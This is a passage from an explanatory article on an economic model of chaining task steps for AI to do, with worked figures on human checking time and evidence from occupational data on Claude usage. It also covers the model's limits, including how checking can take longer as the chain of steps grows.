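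It can even make sense to give AI a step that a person does better. Suppose AI has a 90% chance of success on the first and third steps of a task but only 70% on the second, which takes a person 25 minutes. If each check of AI's work takes 20 minutes, using AI for the second step alone would take an average of 29 minutes of human time, so a person should do that step if it stands alone. But if a person does it as part of the task, the first and third steps need separate checks, and the average total is 69 minutes. If AI does all three steps and a person checks only the final result, the average is 35 minutes.

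The number of possible arrangements grows exponentially with the number of steps, but the best one is easy to find when the job's boundaries are fixed. A computer can find the best arrangement for the first step, then for the first two, and so on, reusing the earlier answers. Demirer and colleagues show that the time this takes grows only with the square of the number of steps.

### Do real jobs follow the model?

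The researchers compared the model with data on the steps in different occupations' work, which of them AI could help with, and which ones people give to Claude. AI tends to do steps that are next to each other. Among occupations with the same share of steps suited to AI, those where these steps are more scattered use AI for fewer of them. AI is also more likely to do a given kind of step in occupations where it does the neighbouring steps.

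This evidence is weaker because a language model put each occupation's steps in order. It may have placed similar steps next to each other, and similar steps are likely to suit AI for the same reasons, so clusters could appear even if chaining saved no time. The comparison of similar steps across occupations is harder to explain this way.

The model helps explain why rewrites went so well. Translating, compiling and testing come one right after another, and software does much of the checking, so people can leave long stretches of the work to agents. Preparing a lecture is similar, because a teacher can hand over the research, slides and examples together and check them at the end. In tutoring, the same kinds of work alternate with questions to the student, so a tutor can hand over less at once. Scalyr's engineers likewise had to keep returning to decisions about what to build.

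But the model assumes that checking the final result takes the same effort however many steps came before it. A polished report can be based on the wrong data, and the data scientist may not notice without going back through the earlier steps. Checking then takes longer as the chain grows, which cancels part of the saving. Sumner could rely on a final check because people had already spent years building up more than a million automatic checks for Bun.
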